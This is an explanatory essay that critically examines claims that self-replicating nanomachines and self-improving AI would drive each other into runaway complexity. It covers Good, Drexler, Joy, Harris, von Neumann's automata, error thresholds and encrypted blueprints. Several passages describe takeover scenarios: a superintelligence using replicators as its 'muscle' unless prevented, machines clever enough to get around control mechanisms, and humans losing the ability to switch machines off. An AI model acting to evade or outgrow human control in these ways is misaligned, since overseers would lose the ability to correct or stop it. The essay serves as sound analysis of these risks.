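# Self-Replicating Nanotechnology, Self-Improving AI and the Claim of Runaway Complexity

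## The claim and its premises

A self-replicating machine makes copies of itself. Living cells and computer viruses do this, and engineers have wondered for decades whether they could build hardware that does too. Around 2000, several writers connected this question to what would happen once computers could design better computers. Their combined answers amount to the claim that tiny self-replicating machines and self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) would each lead to the other, and that the combination would grow in number, ability and complexity faster than people could control it.

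A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself, whether a molecule, a cell, a machine or a program. The replicator at the centre of this claim is the molecular assembler, a proposed nanoscale machine that would build things by putting molecules in place under a program's control. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. According to Freitas and Merkle's survey of the field, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), he described molecular manipulators in 1981 that could hold and position parts with atomic precision. His description introduced mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically bringing the reacting parts together.

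The ribosome, a molecular complex inside every cell, is a partial precedent for a self-replicating machine. It reads instructions from a strand of RNA and builds the protein they specify, including proteins that go into new ribosomes. In his popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler took ribosomes as proof that people could program nanomachines to build complex molecules. An assembler would accept a much wider range of instructions and make almost any stable chemical structure. An assembler is itself such a structure, so with the right program and materials, one assembler would build another, and both could then keep building.

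Self-improvement in an AI system means contributing to its own development or that of its successors. The contribution can range from small, as when a program lays out the circuits of the next chip, to nearly total, as it would be if a program ran a whole AI laboratory.

### Good, Drexler, Vinge and Joy

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that machine self-improvement would run away. He believed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defined such a machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion"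 would "unquestionably" follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because even if every machine can improve on the one before it, the argument doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. Suppose the first generation gains one unit of ability and each later generation gains half as much as its parent did. The gains never stop, but their total never exceeds two units. An explosion requires gains that grow from one generation to the next, or generations that come faster and faster, and the argument alone guarantees neither.

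Drexler described what assemblers could make and what they could destroy. In an often-quoted passage, he imagined artificial "bacteria" that out-compete real ones, blow about like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field came to call this the gray goo problem, though Robert Freitas, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, prefers "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the global environment. Drexler later thought the fear overdone and tried to answer it in a paper, which the Foresight Institute announced in the press release *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004). The foreword to Drexler's book, by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, also connected nanotechnology to machine intelligence. Minsky wrote that people who had learned to make such tiny parts could assemble them into intelligent machines, perhaps with trillions of nanoscopic processors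 working in parallel.

Worries about replicators predate Drexler. Freitas and Merkle trace fears of runaway machine life through every decade from the 1910s on. They quote a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a single "egg machine" growing into an industrial complex of any size, and warned that using it unwisely would quickly lead to ecological disaster. Dyson assumed that the machines' programs would always remain under human control, an assumption that was in dispute thirty years later.

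Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, contributed the idea of a singularity in a 1986 novel and then a 1993 essay. The word comes from mathematics, where 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero. In *The Return of the Krell Machine*, Harris (2001) explains the singularity as the time when computing power becomes, if not infinite, greater than people can imagine. Vinge credited Good with seeing that computers that design computers must progress at least exponentially. The singularity is therefore a claim about both growth and forecasting, since nobody living before it can say much about life after it.

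Then Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, took up the subject in the magazine *Wired*. His article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), emphasized that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines can all copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". He knew runaway copying from computer networks, where at worst it disables a machine or a network, and he warned that copying in the physical world would do physical damage.

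Joy had doubted nanotechnology for years because physicists had told him that it might not work. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy concluded from this that computers could keep improving at their historical rate for another thirty years, so that by 2030 they would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 and could support intelligent robots. He also concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely" within twenty years, a period that has since passed. Once an intelligent robot existed, he thought, it would be a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

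### Harris on which technology comes first

Joy's article treats robots and nanomachines as parallel technologies that both grow out of molecular electronics. Steven B. Harris argued that each would lead to the other. Either full nanotechnology or the singularity might arrive first, he wrote, but the other would probably follow immediately. His essay, which the Gerontology Research Group put online in 2002, takes its title from the film *Forbidden Planet*, in which a machine that creates whatever its makers imagine destroys an alien race in one night.

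Nanotechnology requires molecule-sized computers that copy themselves. If it came first, Harris expected these machines to grow and wire themselves in three dimensions until they reached the complexity that a singularity needs. If superintelligence came first, a computer far faster and brighter than any human would soon work out how to handle matter on the atomic scale with self-replicators, and would use them as its "muscle" for whatever other goals it had, unless somebody actively prevented it.

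The case for self-improving AI is weaker than the case for self-replicating computers. Self-replicating computers supply hardware, and Harris conceded that a computer as powerful as a brain need not perform like a mind. It would also need programs that learn from experience, as people do. Harris argued that "if we assume that self-programming ability follows processing power", the rest comes quickly. His main evidence for this assumption was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and made him suspect that a human was behind the moves. But Deep Blue was one machine playing one game, and it did not design its successor.

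In the other direction, the assumption is that only a lack of knowledge keeps people from building assemblers. Harris himself described another obstacle. Molecular engineering would make it easy to build the tiny computers needed to steer assemblers, but nobody has molecular engineering before the first assemblers exist. Someone has to shrink the tools laboriously, one generation after another. A superintelligence might do that much faster than human engineers, but it does not follow that it would do so immediately.

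Elsewhere, Harris acknowledged physical limits on nanomachines. They could control only chemistry, so they could not turn lead into gold, and friction, heat, molecular damage and the need for constant error correction would limit their speed. He placed their powers somewhere between those of biology and a *Star Trek* transporter. He found it hard to predict when nanotechnology would arrive, but was more confident about the timing of the singularity because computing power had grown smoothly for a century. Following the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he expected machines to match the raw power of a human brain between 2015 and 2030, and he thought the singularity quite probable before the middle of the 21st century.

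Soon afterwards, Kurzweil told a committee of the House of Representatives to expect increasing overlap between nanotechnology and AI (*Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*). In May 2003 the House passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a safety study. The study's topics, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, included self-replicating nanoscale machines and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. The final law, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, kept both topics in a study on the responsible development of nanotechnology.

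### The argument in numbered steps

Good, Drexler, Vinge, Joy and Harris each supplied pieces. Set in order, the pieces make this argument, which is a reconstruction and not a quotation from any one of them:

1. Replicators multiply exponentially, because every copy makes further copies.
2. Replicators can build computers, so computing power grows along with them.
3. More computing power yields better designers, meaning machine minds that outdo human engineers.
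4. Better designers yield better replicators, and the cycle starts again from a higher level.
5. Human control grows more slowly than the replicators and the minds do.
6. So their complexity escapes human control.

Drexler and Joy both held that artificial replicators could multiply explosively. The further claim that these replicators would supply computing power is Harris's, and Minsky's foreword points toward it. Joy instead expected cheap computing to come from the electronics industry, which would build molecular circuits for profit without any need for replication. If ordinary factories can provide enough computing power, a self-improving AI does not need nanotechnology, and the supposed dependence between the two is no longer mutual.

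The step from computing power to better designers relies on Good, Vinge and Harris. The return step, from better designers to better small machines, relies on Harris and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec expected intelligent machinery to work "on an ever faster, ever smaller scale" once the slow pace of human learning no longer held it back.

These texts mostly assert that control lags behind, and support this with analogies. Harris compared people who try to confine a superintelligence to chimpanzees guarding Alcatraz, and pointed out that governments could do little even about junk e-mail. His better argument was that people do not know how to program a mind superior to their own, so such a mind will have to program itself by learning, and its makers will not fully understand it. Joy complained of "no plan, no control, no brakes." After a career spent struggling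 to make software reliable, he thought that engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design things.

The clearest statement of the conclusion, that complexity escapes control, comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy quotes the passage, which he found in a book by Kurzweil. Kaczynski predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions brought better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for humans to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This account involves no replicators and no explosion. People lose control by becoming dependent on machines, which could happen slowly. If Kaczynski was right about that, the conclusion could be true even if most of the numbered steps were false.

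### Control in the place of food

In his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Malthus argued that unchecked population grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in each period, while food grows arithmetically, increasing by the same amount in each period. If both start at 1, and population doubles each period while food increases by 1, then after nine periods population is 512 and food is 10.

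The argument about runaway replicators has the same structure, with control in place of food. Machines multiply exponentially, while laws, inspectors and human understanding increase only linearly. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil gives a reason why control might indeed grow more slowly. He says most long-range forecasters take an "intuitive linear" view of technology, although its history has been exponential, so they dramatically underestimate future progress. Institutions that plan on such forecasts will prepare too little.

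The analogy fails in an important respect, though. In Malthus, the population consumes food and stops growing when food runs short. Replicators do not consume control, so a shortage of it does not slow them. The argument about control therefore uses Malthus's comparison of two rates without his mechanism for bringing them back together. That makes its conclusion bleaker than his, but it also means that his reasoning about famine does not support it.

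Control also has no obvious unit, and it need not grow at the same rate as the thing being controlled. Freitas and Merkle describe designs in which a machine can copy itself only while it receives instructions from an outside transmitter. Switching off one transmitter would stop a million such machines from copying themselves as easily as it would stop ten, so their growth in number does not outpace control. Growth may outpace control if machines are deliberately built without this dependence or are intelligent enough to get around it.

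Control can also be exponential rather than arithmetic if the defenders replicate. Drexler proposed an "active shield", a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, and Harris noted that defensive nanomachines against gray goo are always possible in theory. If attackers grow exponentially at rate a and defenders at rate b, the ratio of attackers to defenders changes as e^((a−b)t), so the outcome depends on which rate is larger and who started first. Joy rejected the shield because it might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body, and because he did not believe that anyone could have shields ready in time.

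Sceptics use Malthus to argue the opposite, that exponential growth ends because resources run out. Freitas and Merkle apply this to machines. The textbook model of unlimited growth is N(t) = N₀e^(Rt), where N₀ is the starting number and R, the "Malthusian parameter", is the birth rate minus the death rate. The model holds only while the replicators have plenty of material, energy and information, can get rid of their waste, have room to move, and do not die or fall to predators too often. If any of these conditions fails, growth slows from exponential to a power of time, or stops.

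Geometry alone can stop exponential growth. Freitas and Merkle quote a calculation for six-sided replicating units that spread across a flat surface, each placing its copies next to itself. Doubling stops after five generations because neighbours have blocked the free sides. After that, only the units at the edge can reproduce, and the total grows with the square of time.

The standard equation for growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation, dN/dt = RN(1 − N/K), where K is the largest population the environment can support and R is now the growth rate per head without crowding. The population follows an S-shaped curve. Its growth rate per head is still 99 per cent of R when the population is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, and falls to half of R when it reaches half the ceiling.

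Limited resources prevent the number of copies from growing forever, but they do not guarantee that growth will stop while the number is still harmless. If the resource is the planet's living matter, growth stops only once the gray goo has consumed it all. A shortage of raw material also sets no particular limit on how intelligent a machine can become with the material it already has.

### Copies, ability and complexity

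A population of machines can "run away" in number, in ability or in functional complexity. Ability is what the machines can accomplish and how well. Functional complexity is the number of different things they can do and how far those things depend on one another. The meaning of "run away" shifts between these three in the argument, and a small example shows how they differ.

Freitas and Merkle note that computer worms are replicators that typically take up only a few kilobytes. If a worm of 4 kilobytes, or about 33,000 bits, doubles twenty times, there will be just over a million worms, each able to do only what the first could. Describing them all, apart from their locations, takes the original 33,000 bits plus a few more to give their approximate number, so complexity has hardly increased.

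Greater numbers can bring a crude kind of ability, since a million worms can choke a network that one worm could not. Harris went further, using bees as his example. He reported that if someone moves a dish of sugar water a fixed distance from the hive each day, the bees will one day be waiting at the next spot. He believed the colony was capable of more complex learned behaviour than any single bee. But bees inherit the means of working together. Identical worms that exchange no information don't gain this kind of ability from greater numbers, and somebody would have to design the links between them.

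More computing power does not automatically give a mind new kinds of ability, either. Vinge remarked that a dog's mind, however much it was sped up, would still not be human. Harris answered that dogs also have short attention spans and poor memories, and lack hands and brain circuits for language. If all of these were remedied, he argued, and some speed and training added, the dog would probably no longer be a dog. That may be true, but most of the items on his list are new functions and only one is speed. Harris therefore grants Vinge's point, since somebody or something has to supply the extra complexity.

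Evolution is the only process by which copying might produce greater complexity without a designer. Harris thought that gray goo would face the same evolutionary pressures as the rest of life and "won't stay primitive forever". To evolve, the machines must make copying errors, pass them on, and survive enough of them for selection to work, and an engineer can try to design the machines to prevent each of these conditions. Harris did not estimate how long the process would take. Freitas and Merkle replied in 2004 that replication is so much simpler than intelligence that the earliest artificial replicators would carry no AI.

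## Von Neumann's theory of machines that build more complex machines

Decades before Drexler and Harris, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine more complicated than itself. He lectured on the question at the University of Illinois in December 1949 and began a longer manuscript in 1952, but he died in 1957 without finishing it. His colleague Arthur Burks edited both texts, completed the design, and published the result as von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). In this theory, an automaton is a machine that moves from one state to the next by fixed rules.

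Von Neumann started from two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. In general, a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of its product as well as rules for doing the work, so the product should be simpler than the builder. A line of machines that build machines should then get simpler with each generation. The second observation is that living things descend from much simpler ancestors, which cannot have contained a description of what they would become.

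Von Neumann's solution was to argue that machines below some minimum size can only build machines simpler than themselves. Above that size, a machine can build others at least as complex as itself, and the process can become "explosive". He thought the threshold was probably in the millions of parts, if the parts come in one or two dozen simple kinds. He said he had no good estimate, so this figure is a rough guess.

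He also had no definition of the "complication" that was supposed to grow. He used the word for how involved a machine's purposeful operations are, rather than how involved the machine itself is. This is close to what this account calls functional complexity. He called the concept "vague, unscientific, and imperfect" and resorted to counting parts, the crudest measure available. He pointed out that physicists had to study simple mechanical and thermal systems for a long time before they could define energy and entropy properly. He expected that defining complexity would also require studying examples, and he meant his self-reproducing machine to be one of them.

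### A constructor, a copier and a controller

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks reconstructed a list of eight kinds of part from listeners' notes and memories of earlier lectures. Four kinds handle signals, and the others are a rigid bar, a "muscle" that contracts, an organ that welds parts together and an organ that cuts them apart. Von Neumann left fuel and energy for later. He knew that a theorist could choose the parts badly. If the parts are as capable as whole organisms, nothing is left to explain, and if they are single atoms, the theorist gets stuck in physics before reaching the question of organization.

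The machine has three components and a description. The description of any machine X, written φ(X), is a chain of rigid bars that records a binary code.

- The constructor, A, reads φ(X) and builds X from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, takes any description and duplicates it.
- The controller, C, runs B and then A, ties the remaining copy of the description to the new machine, and cuts the two loose.

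None of these can reproduce by itself. The constructor needs a description that it cannot make, and the copier makes only descriptions. But the combined machine A + B + C can reproduce if it starts with its own description, φ(A + B + C). B duplicates the description, A uses one copy to build a second A + B + C, and C attaches the other copy to the new machine, which then has everything the first one started with.

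Burks noticed that if B makes only two copies of the description, A consumes one and the offspring takes the other, so the parent has no description left and cannot reproduce again. The number of complete machines stays at one. B must make three copies for one complete machine to become two.

Von Neumann's design uses the description in two ways. The constructor, A, follows it as instructions, and the copier, B, copies it without interpreting it. The description has to cover only A, B and C, because the offspring gets its own description from B. Otherwise the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. In the later version of his theory, which replaces floating parts with a grid of cells, von Neumann showed that a machine occupying N cells needs a description at least 2N + 12 cells long, so the description could never fit inside the machine's own body.

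Von Neumann's machine copies itself from a description rather than by inspecting its own body. He argued that inspection means stimulating each part and watching how it reacts, which would change a working machine, whereas a description stays the same while the copier reads it. He also suspected that a machine working out its own description by inspecting itself would run into logical paradoxes, though he did not prove this.

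### How offspring inherit a change

Von Neumann then added some extra machinery, D, which can do anything at all besides reproduction. The full machine is A + B + C + D, and it carries φ(A + B + C + D). Now let an accident change one symbol in the part of the description that covers D, so that it describes a different device, D′:

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D′) → (A + B + C + D′) + φ(A + B + C + D′)

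The parent on the left still has the old D. Its constructor follows the altered instructions and builds D′, and its copier duplicates the altered description. The offspring on the right therefore has D′ in both its body and its description, and will pass D′ on to its own offspring.

Damage to D in the parent's body disappears in the next generation if the description is intact. A random change to the body of A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing properly, while a change to the description of one of them usually produces sterile offspring. Von Neumann compared these cases to lethal and inheritable mutations in biology. He wanted the definition of self-reproduction to include the ability to inherit mutations, since otherwise a growing crystal would qualify.

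This arrangement lets complexity grow because the constructor is general. It can build anything its code can describe, so a more elaborate D needs a longer description but not a better constructor. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-replicators, quotes Freeman Dyson's remark that evolution works the same way. As organisms became more complex, they only had to modify and extend their genetic instructions, not redesign their basic biochemical machinery.

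A machine with the body A + B + C can carry the description φ(A + B + C + D) and build offspring with a more complex body than its own. But the parent already had the description of D, and von Neumann held that a description of a thing is as complex as the thing, so the complexity has only moved from the description into the body. Complexity really increases when the description itself improves, and nothing in A, B or C produces such improvements. They have to come from random errors that natural selection sorts, or from somebody who writes a better description.

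### Possible, but not inevitable

Barry McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000), argues that von Neumann's problem was the growth of complexity, and that reproduction was a means of solving it. In his view, many commentators misread the work as a proof that machines can reproduce, and then wonder why von Neumann needed so large a design when far simpler patterns can copy themselves. The constructor defines a family of machines, one for every possible description D, ranging from very simple to arbitrarily complex. Every member can reproduce, and changes to the description connect one member to another, so there are routes from simple machines to complex ones along which each machine can build the next.

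The proof is useful because it removes the apparent barrier to machines building more complex machines, but it does not show that a population of machines will become more complex. Random changes may be unlikely to produce the necessary intermediate designs, or simpler relatives may outcompete them. The proof also gives no rate, so it cannot support a claim that complexity will grow exponentially, quickly, or at all within a given time.

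Von Neumann set himself five questions and promised positive answers to those about construction and self-reproduction. Another question, about evolution, was whether machines can progress from simpler types to more complicated and more efficient ones. He answered it only in part because he thought it needed a clearer formulation, especially of the word "efficiency".

His machines, as designed, would also be poorly suited to evolution. In the grid version, each cell can take 29 states, and a machine with its description fills about 200,000 cells. No one ran even a simplified version until 1995. *From Idea to Reality* notes that the design cannot repair itself and is very vulnerable to outside damage. Von Neumann expected unpredictable malfunctions when a growing line of machines ran into other active machines. Natural selection depends on competition between organisms, and he mentioned such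 conflicts as a possible cause of evolution, but he added that the conditions for this might be complicated. Later researchers have studied these conditions in self-replicating loops and digital organisms.

### The error threshold

Random copying errors can supply the changes, but too many will destroy the description faster than selection can preserve it. The chemist Manfred Eigen derived the limit on the error rate in 1971.

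Let a description have L symbols, and let the copier get each symbol wrong with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Now suppose that one description is the best, and that a machine carrying it produces s times as many offspring as a machine carrying any other version. Only a fraction e^(−uL) of its offspring are perfect copies, so its effective advantage is s × e^(−uL). The best version survives if this number is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the maximum length:

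L < ln(s) / u

If s = 10 and u = 0.01, then ln(10) is about 2.3 and the limit is about 230 symbols. When the population settles down, the best version makes up a share (sQ − 1)/(s − 1) of it, where Q is the chance of a perfect copy. The share shrinks well before the limit:

| Length in symbols | Chance of a perfect copy | Effective advantage | Best version's share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
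| 100 | 37% | 3.7 | 30% |
| 200 | 13% | 1.3 | 4% |
| 230 | 10% | 0.99 | none |
| 300 | 5% | 0.49 | none |

Past the limit, the best machine still has ten times as many offspring as its rivals, but too few are accurate copies to replace it. The population gradually becomes a mix of damaged versions.

The maximum length depends much more on copying accuracy than on advantage. Raising s from 10 to 1,000 only triples the maximum, to about 690 symbols, while a tenfold cut in the error rate raises it tenfold, to 2,300. Complexity that grows by lengthening the description therefore requires increasingly accurate copying. The formula simplifies by treating all inferior versions as equally bad and ignoring errors that happen to restore the original. L should also count only the symbols that affect reproduction, because selection does not preserve D if D has no effect on how many offspring a machine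 leaves.

The threshold is unlikely to limit a well-engineered machine. With s = 10, a description of 200,000 symbols survives if the copier makes fewer than one error in about 87,000 symbols, and ordinary digital equipment makes far fewer. But the better the copier, the less variation there is for selection to act on. Freitas and Merkle adopt a distinction from the theory of evolution. Replicators that multiply and inherit but never vary are "units of selection", and only those that also vary are "units of evolution". Competition between units of selection can change which existing design is most common but cannot produce a new one.

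### Why designed machines may be too brittle to evolve

Even if copying errors do occur, they may be useless, as Drexler argued in a 1989 paper, *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems: Contrasts in Evolutionary Capacity*. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009) reprints his summary of it. A system can evolve only if it regularly still works and stays competitive after small, uncoordinated changes to its structure. Organisms have to meet this condition, and it shapes how they are organized and how they develop. Designed machines generally do not meet it, because nobody needs them to.

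Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution*, a short comment on the paper, gives the example of an engineer replacing a quarter-inch pipe with a half-inch one. The fittings, valves and supports must change too. Suppose this takes ten particular changes, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any one copy. The chance of all ten happening in the same copy is 1 in 10²⁰. If they happen one at a time, the pipe does not fit in any of the intermediate machines.

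Von Neumann observed that engineers designed the computers of his day to stop at the first error, because a single fault is easier to find than several at once. An organism, by contrast, works around most of its errors and keeps going. A system as complex as an organism, he said, "would not run for a millisecond" if it had to catch and correct every fault. He connected this tolerance with the independence of the organism's parts, which can reorganize themselves when something fails.

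A good objection to Drexler in the same comment is that variation happens in the genome, not in the body. If the genome is a highly compressed code, changing one bit might enlarge the pipe and all its fittings together. A machine with a rigid body could therefore still be evolvable, provided that workable designs lie close to each other in the code.

The form of the description affects how easily a machine can evolve. Von Neumann's grid machine uses a blueprint that lists the state of every cell, so altering one symbol changes one cell. A recipe gives steps for growing the machine, so one change can have large, coordinated effects. Freitas and Merkle note that designers can make machines less evolvable by using blueprints instead of recipes. They also advise against letting machines exchange genetic material or lengthen their descriptions. The restriction on length would directly cap the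 growth of D.

Not all engineering is brittle, either. Calcott (2014) complains that debates about evolution and engineering rely too much on simple mechanical examples, and he turns to software, where programmers constantly make small changes to large systems. This practice shows that designers can build systems that are easy to change if they want to, but not that random changes would work, because programmers choose their changes. Drexler's argument is best read as a prediction about machines whose designers are not trying to make them easy to change, and it leaves open what careless or hostile designers might build.

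### Encrypted blueprints and deliberate changes

Brittleness can also be a deliberate safety feature. The Foresight Guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle reprint and helped to draft, propose that any device carrying enough information to describe its own manufacture should encrypt that information, so that any copying error randomizes the blueprint. In von Neumann's terms, B would copy an encrypted description, and A would have to decrypt it before building. A single wrong symbol would then turn the instructions for the entire machine into nonsense instead of changing D into D′, so no working offspring would inherit the change.

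The proposal needs a cipher that makes every part of the decrypted blueprint depend on every part of the encrypted text, and cryptographers know how to build one. Some common ciphers encrypt each bit separately, so a mutation that flips one bit of the encrypted text changes only one bit of the blueprint. Others confine the damage to a small block.

A checksum, a short number computed from the whole blueprint, has much the same effect. The machine recomputes the number before it builds anything, and halts or destroys itself if the result is wrong. With a 32-bit checksum, about one random corruption in four billion would go undetected.

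Both methods protect only the description. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, about "physical mutation", in which a badly built robot arm might tend to build other arms with the same fault even though the blueprint is unchanged. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point by comparing such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A minimal assembler that Drexler proposed in 1992 has about 20 million atoms, and Freitas and Merkle report that it could make as many as one error per 100 million operations. If each atom takes one operation, nearly one assembler in five would contain an error. Most such errors would presumably be harmless or fatal and would not reproduce themselves, but encryption would not stop the ones that did.

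Encryption does not affect how fast the machines multiply, because an accurate copy reproduces as fast as before. It also does not stop a designer who has the key from decrypting the blueprint, improving D, encrypting the result and releasing the new machine. Every descendant will inherit the improvement, and encryption will protect the new design from random damage as well as it protected the old one.

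Dyson, commenting on the Guidelines, was most interested in encryption as a defence against hijacking. A secret key would stop an outsider from quietly editing existing machines, but an outsider who can build a replicator from scratch can leave the encryption out.

Drexler's argument about brittleness does not constrain designers either. He says designed systems can change more freely than organisms because a designer can alter many parts at once and learn from intermediate designs that would never work as physical machines. An engineer could make all ten changes to the plumbing in an afternoon. Drexler's argument therefore gives some reassurance about accidental evolution, but if anything it suggests that deliberate change could go faster.

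The designer could also be a machine. Von Neumann saw no difficulty in adding logical devices that would let an automaton modify its own description in response to what happened to it, though he said the idea needed considerable further analysis. An automaton with an encrypted blueprint would need the key to do this. It would also have to tell good modifications from bad ones, which neither the copier nor the constructor can do. Freitas and Merkle therefore treat a replicator as less safe the more it can learn from its surroundings and the more memory it can pass to its offspring. A replicator that only copies a fixed, encrypted blueprint contains no designer, so any useful addition to its complexity would have to come from outside.

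## Whether replication is simpler than intelligence

A replicator with an artificial intelligence on board could redesign itself. Freitas and Merkle expected the first replicators to be built without one, because an artificial intelligence needs far more computing power and memory than copying does.

They put the computing power of a human-level mind at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, and noted that other methods give estimates from 10¹² to 10¹⁷. The chess computer Deep Blue performed about 10¹². Nanorobots would need much less. An artificial red blood cell, which exists only as a design, might need about 10³ operations a second, far fewer than an old Apple II home computer could perform. An artificial white cell might need 10⁶, and a robot that repairs living cells 10⁶ to 10⁹. Even 10⁹ is 10,000 times less than the 10¹³ they gave as the minimum for a human-level mind.

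Estimates of human memory vary much more widely. The lowest that Freitas and Merkle cite is about 200 megabytes, or 1.6 × 10⁹ bits, for what a person can consciously recall. Counting one bit for each synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits. Counting everything the brain takes in over a lifetime gives about 2 × 10¹⁸, and counting every nerve impulse gives 10²⁰. Describing known replicators, whether mechanical, biological or software, takes between 10² and 10¹² bits. Freitas and Merkle thought the true figures for replicators were probably lower, because many of the descriptions contain repetition. Human DNA nominally holds 6 × 10⁹ bits, but one short sequence occurs in it 300,000 times, and they estimated that compression could reduce the total to below 10⁸ bits.

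They also considered a much lower estimate for a mind. In the 1970s the astronomer Carl Sagan quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a million bits, all in the right places, might be enough for a true intellect. The simplest self-copying programs take 16 to 808 bits, so even by that estimate replicators would be a thousand to a hundred thousand times simpler than minds.

Minsky did not remember making this exact claim. He traced it to his 1968 book, where he had counted elements of knowledge, not bits. He had written that a machine would need about 100,000 elements to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organized, should be enough for "a very great intelligence". He told readers who disagreed that they could multiply by ten. Since then, two projects had each collected about a million items of common sense, and Minsky suspected that each collection was still at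 least ten times too small to match a poorly informed person. His new guess was 10 to 100 million units of knowledge at a few hundred bits each. He reckoned this came to a few hundred megabytes, so a mind might fit on a 700-megabyte CD. At 300 bits a unit, his range runs from about 400 megabytes to nearly 4 gigabytes, and only the lower part fits. Either way, the total is thousands of times larger than the figure Sagan reported.

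Freitas and Merkle also cited the history of life as evidence that replication is simpler than intelligence. The first replicators may have appeared only about 0.8 billion years after the Earth formed, whereas human-level intelligence took another 3.5 billion years or more, using the same organic materials. But natural selection cannot begin until something replicates, so intelligence had to evolve second however hard or easy it was. Engineers can build an intelligent computer without first building a self-replicating one. The long delay may indicate that intelligence is hard to evolve, but it is weak evidence about which of the two is harder to design.

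From this they concluded that early replicators would carry no AI unless their designers made it a principal objective. Including an AI would make a replicator much harder to build and more dangerous. They also forecast that "basic multifunctional replicators" could probably be built long before an AI.

### Blueprints and memories

The figures for processing speed describe artificial blood cells and repair robots, which are medical devices that a factory would make. Elsewhere in the book, Freitas and Merkle advise that such devices should not replicate at all. The devices' modest computers suggest that a nanorobot can do delicate work without a mind, but they don't show how much computing a machine needs to find materials and build a copy of itself. Bacteria, which copy themselves without anything resembling a mind, are better evidence that replication doesn't require intelligence.

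The low estimate for human memory, 1.6 × 10⁹ bits, falls well inside the range for replicators and is smaller than the uncompressed human genome. If the genome is compressed to 10⁸ bits, human memory is 16 times larger. The gap becomes enormous only with higher estimates of memory, such as one bit per synapse.

A more basic problem is that the two sides of the comparison measure different things. The replicator's figure is the length of a blueprint, while the mind's figure is the amount of information stored in a finished brain, much of it learned after birth. A fair comparison would use the blueprints of both or the finished machines of both. Freitas and Merkle themselves estimate that fewer than 10⁸ bits specify a human being, who can both reproduce and think.

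The genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* is a good candidate for the blueprint of something that only replicates. Freitas and Merkle give its length as 1,160,148 bits. The compressed human genome is at most 86 times as long. The brain accounts for only part of the extra length, which also has to specify bones, blood, an immune system and everything else a bacterium lacks. Mammals in general have genomes of several billion bits before compression, though most show little ability to engineer things.

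A genome this small cannot list the brain's connections individually, because each of its 10⁸ bits would have to specify 100,000 of the 10¹³ synapses. The online discussion *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* considers one inborn connection, between a cell group in the hypothalamus and another in the brainstem. Nothing in the chemistry of proteins favours this connection over countless useless ones, so some stretch of DNA must specify it. The whole body has only about 25,000 genes, which limits how many connections can be specified this way. The genome must therefore encode general rules for growing a brain, and most of the detail must come from learning.

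Bits are also a poor measure of what a thing can do. Freitas and Merkle estimate that the 2003 release of Microsoft Windows took up 2.4 × 10¹⁰ bits, about four times the capacity of Minsky's CD, yet Windows was not more intelligent than a person.

### What a short description leaves out

The 16-bit replicator is the one-line program "1 LIST", written for the Commodore PET, a home computer of the late 1970s. LIST displays whatever program is in memory, so the program displays itself. Freitas and Merkle credit the observation to a ninth-grade student, William Sommerfeld, who pointed out in 1981 that the machine stores this line in two bytes. The computer and its BASIC interpreter do almost all of the copying, and the 16 bits don't describe either of them.

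The 808-bit program does more of the copying itself. It is a single 101-character line of C, and it works much like an English instruction to print a sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks, where the sentence is the instruction itself. The program holds a text and uses it once as a pattern to follow and once as data to copy, as von Neumann's machine does with its description. But it too needs a computer and a compiler, and it produces only a printout, which somebody has to load into a machine before it can print anything.

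Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a thing, given a stated environment and set of parts. L(X | E) is the length of the description of X when environment E already exists. If E does not exist, the description must also specify whatever X needs from it, and the total can be as much as L(E) + L(X | E). For "1 LIST", L(X | E) is 16 bits, while L(E) is the number of bits needed to specify a working computer.

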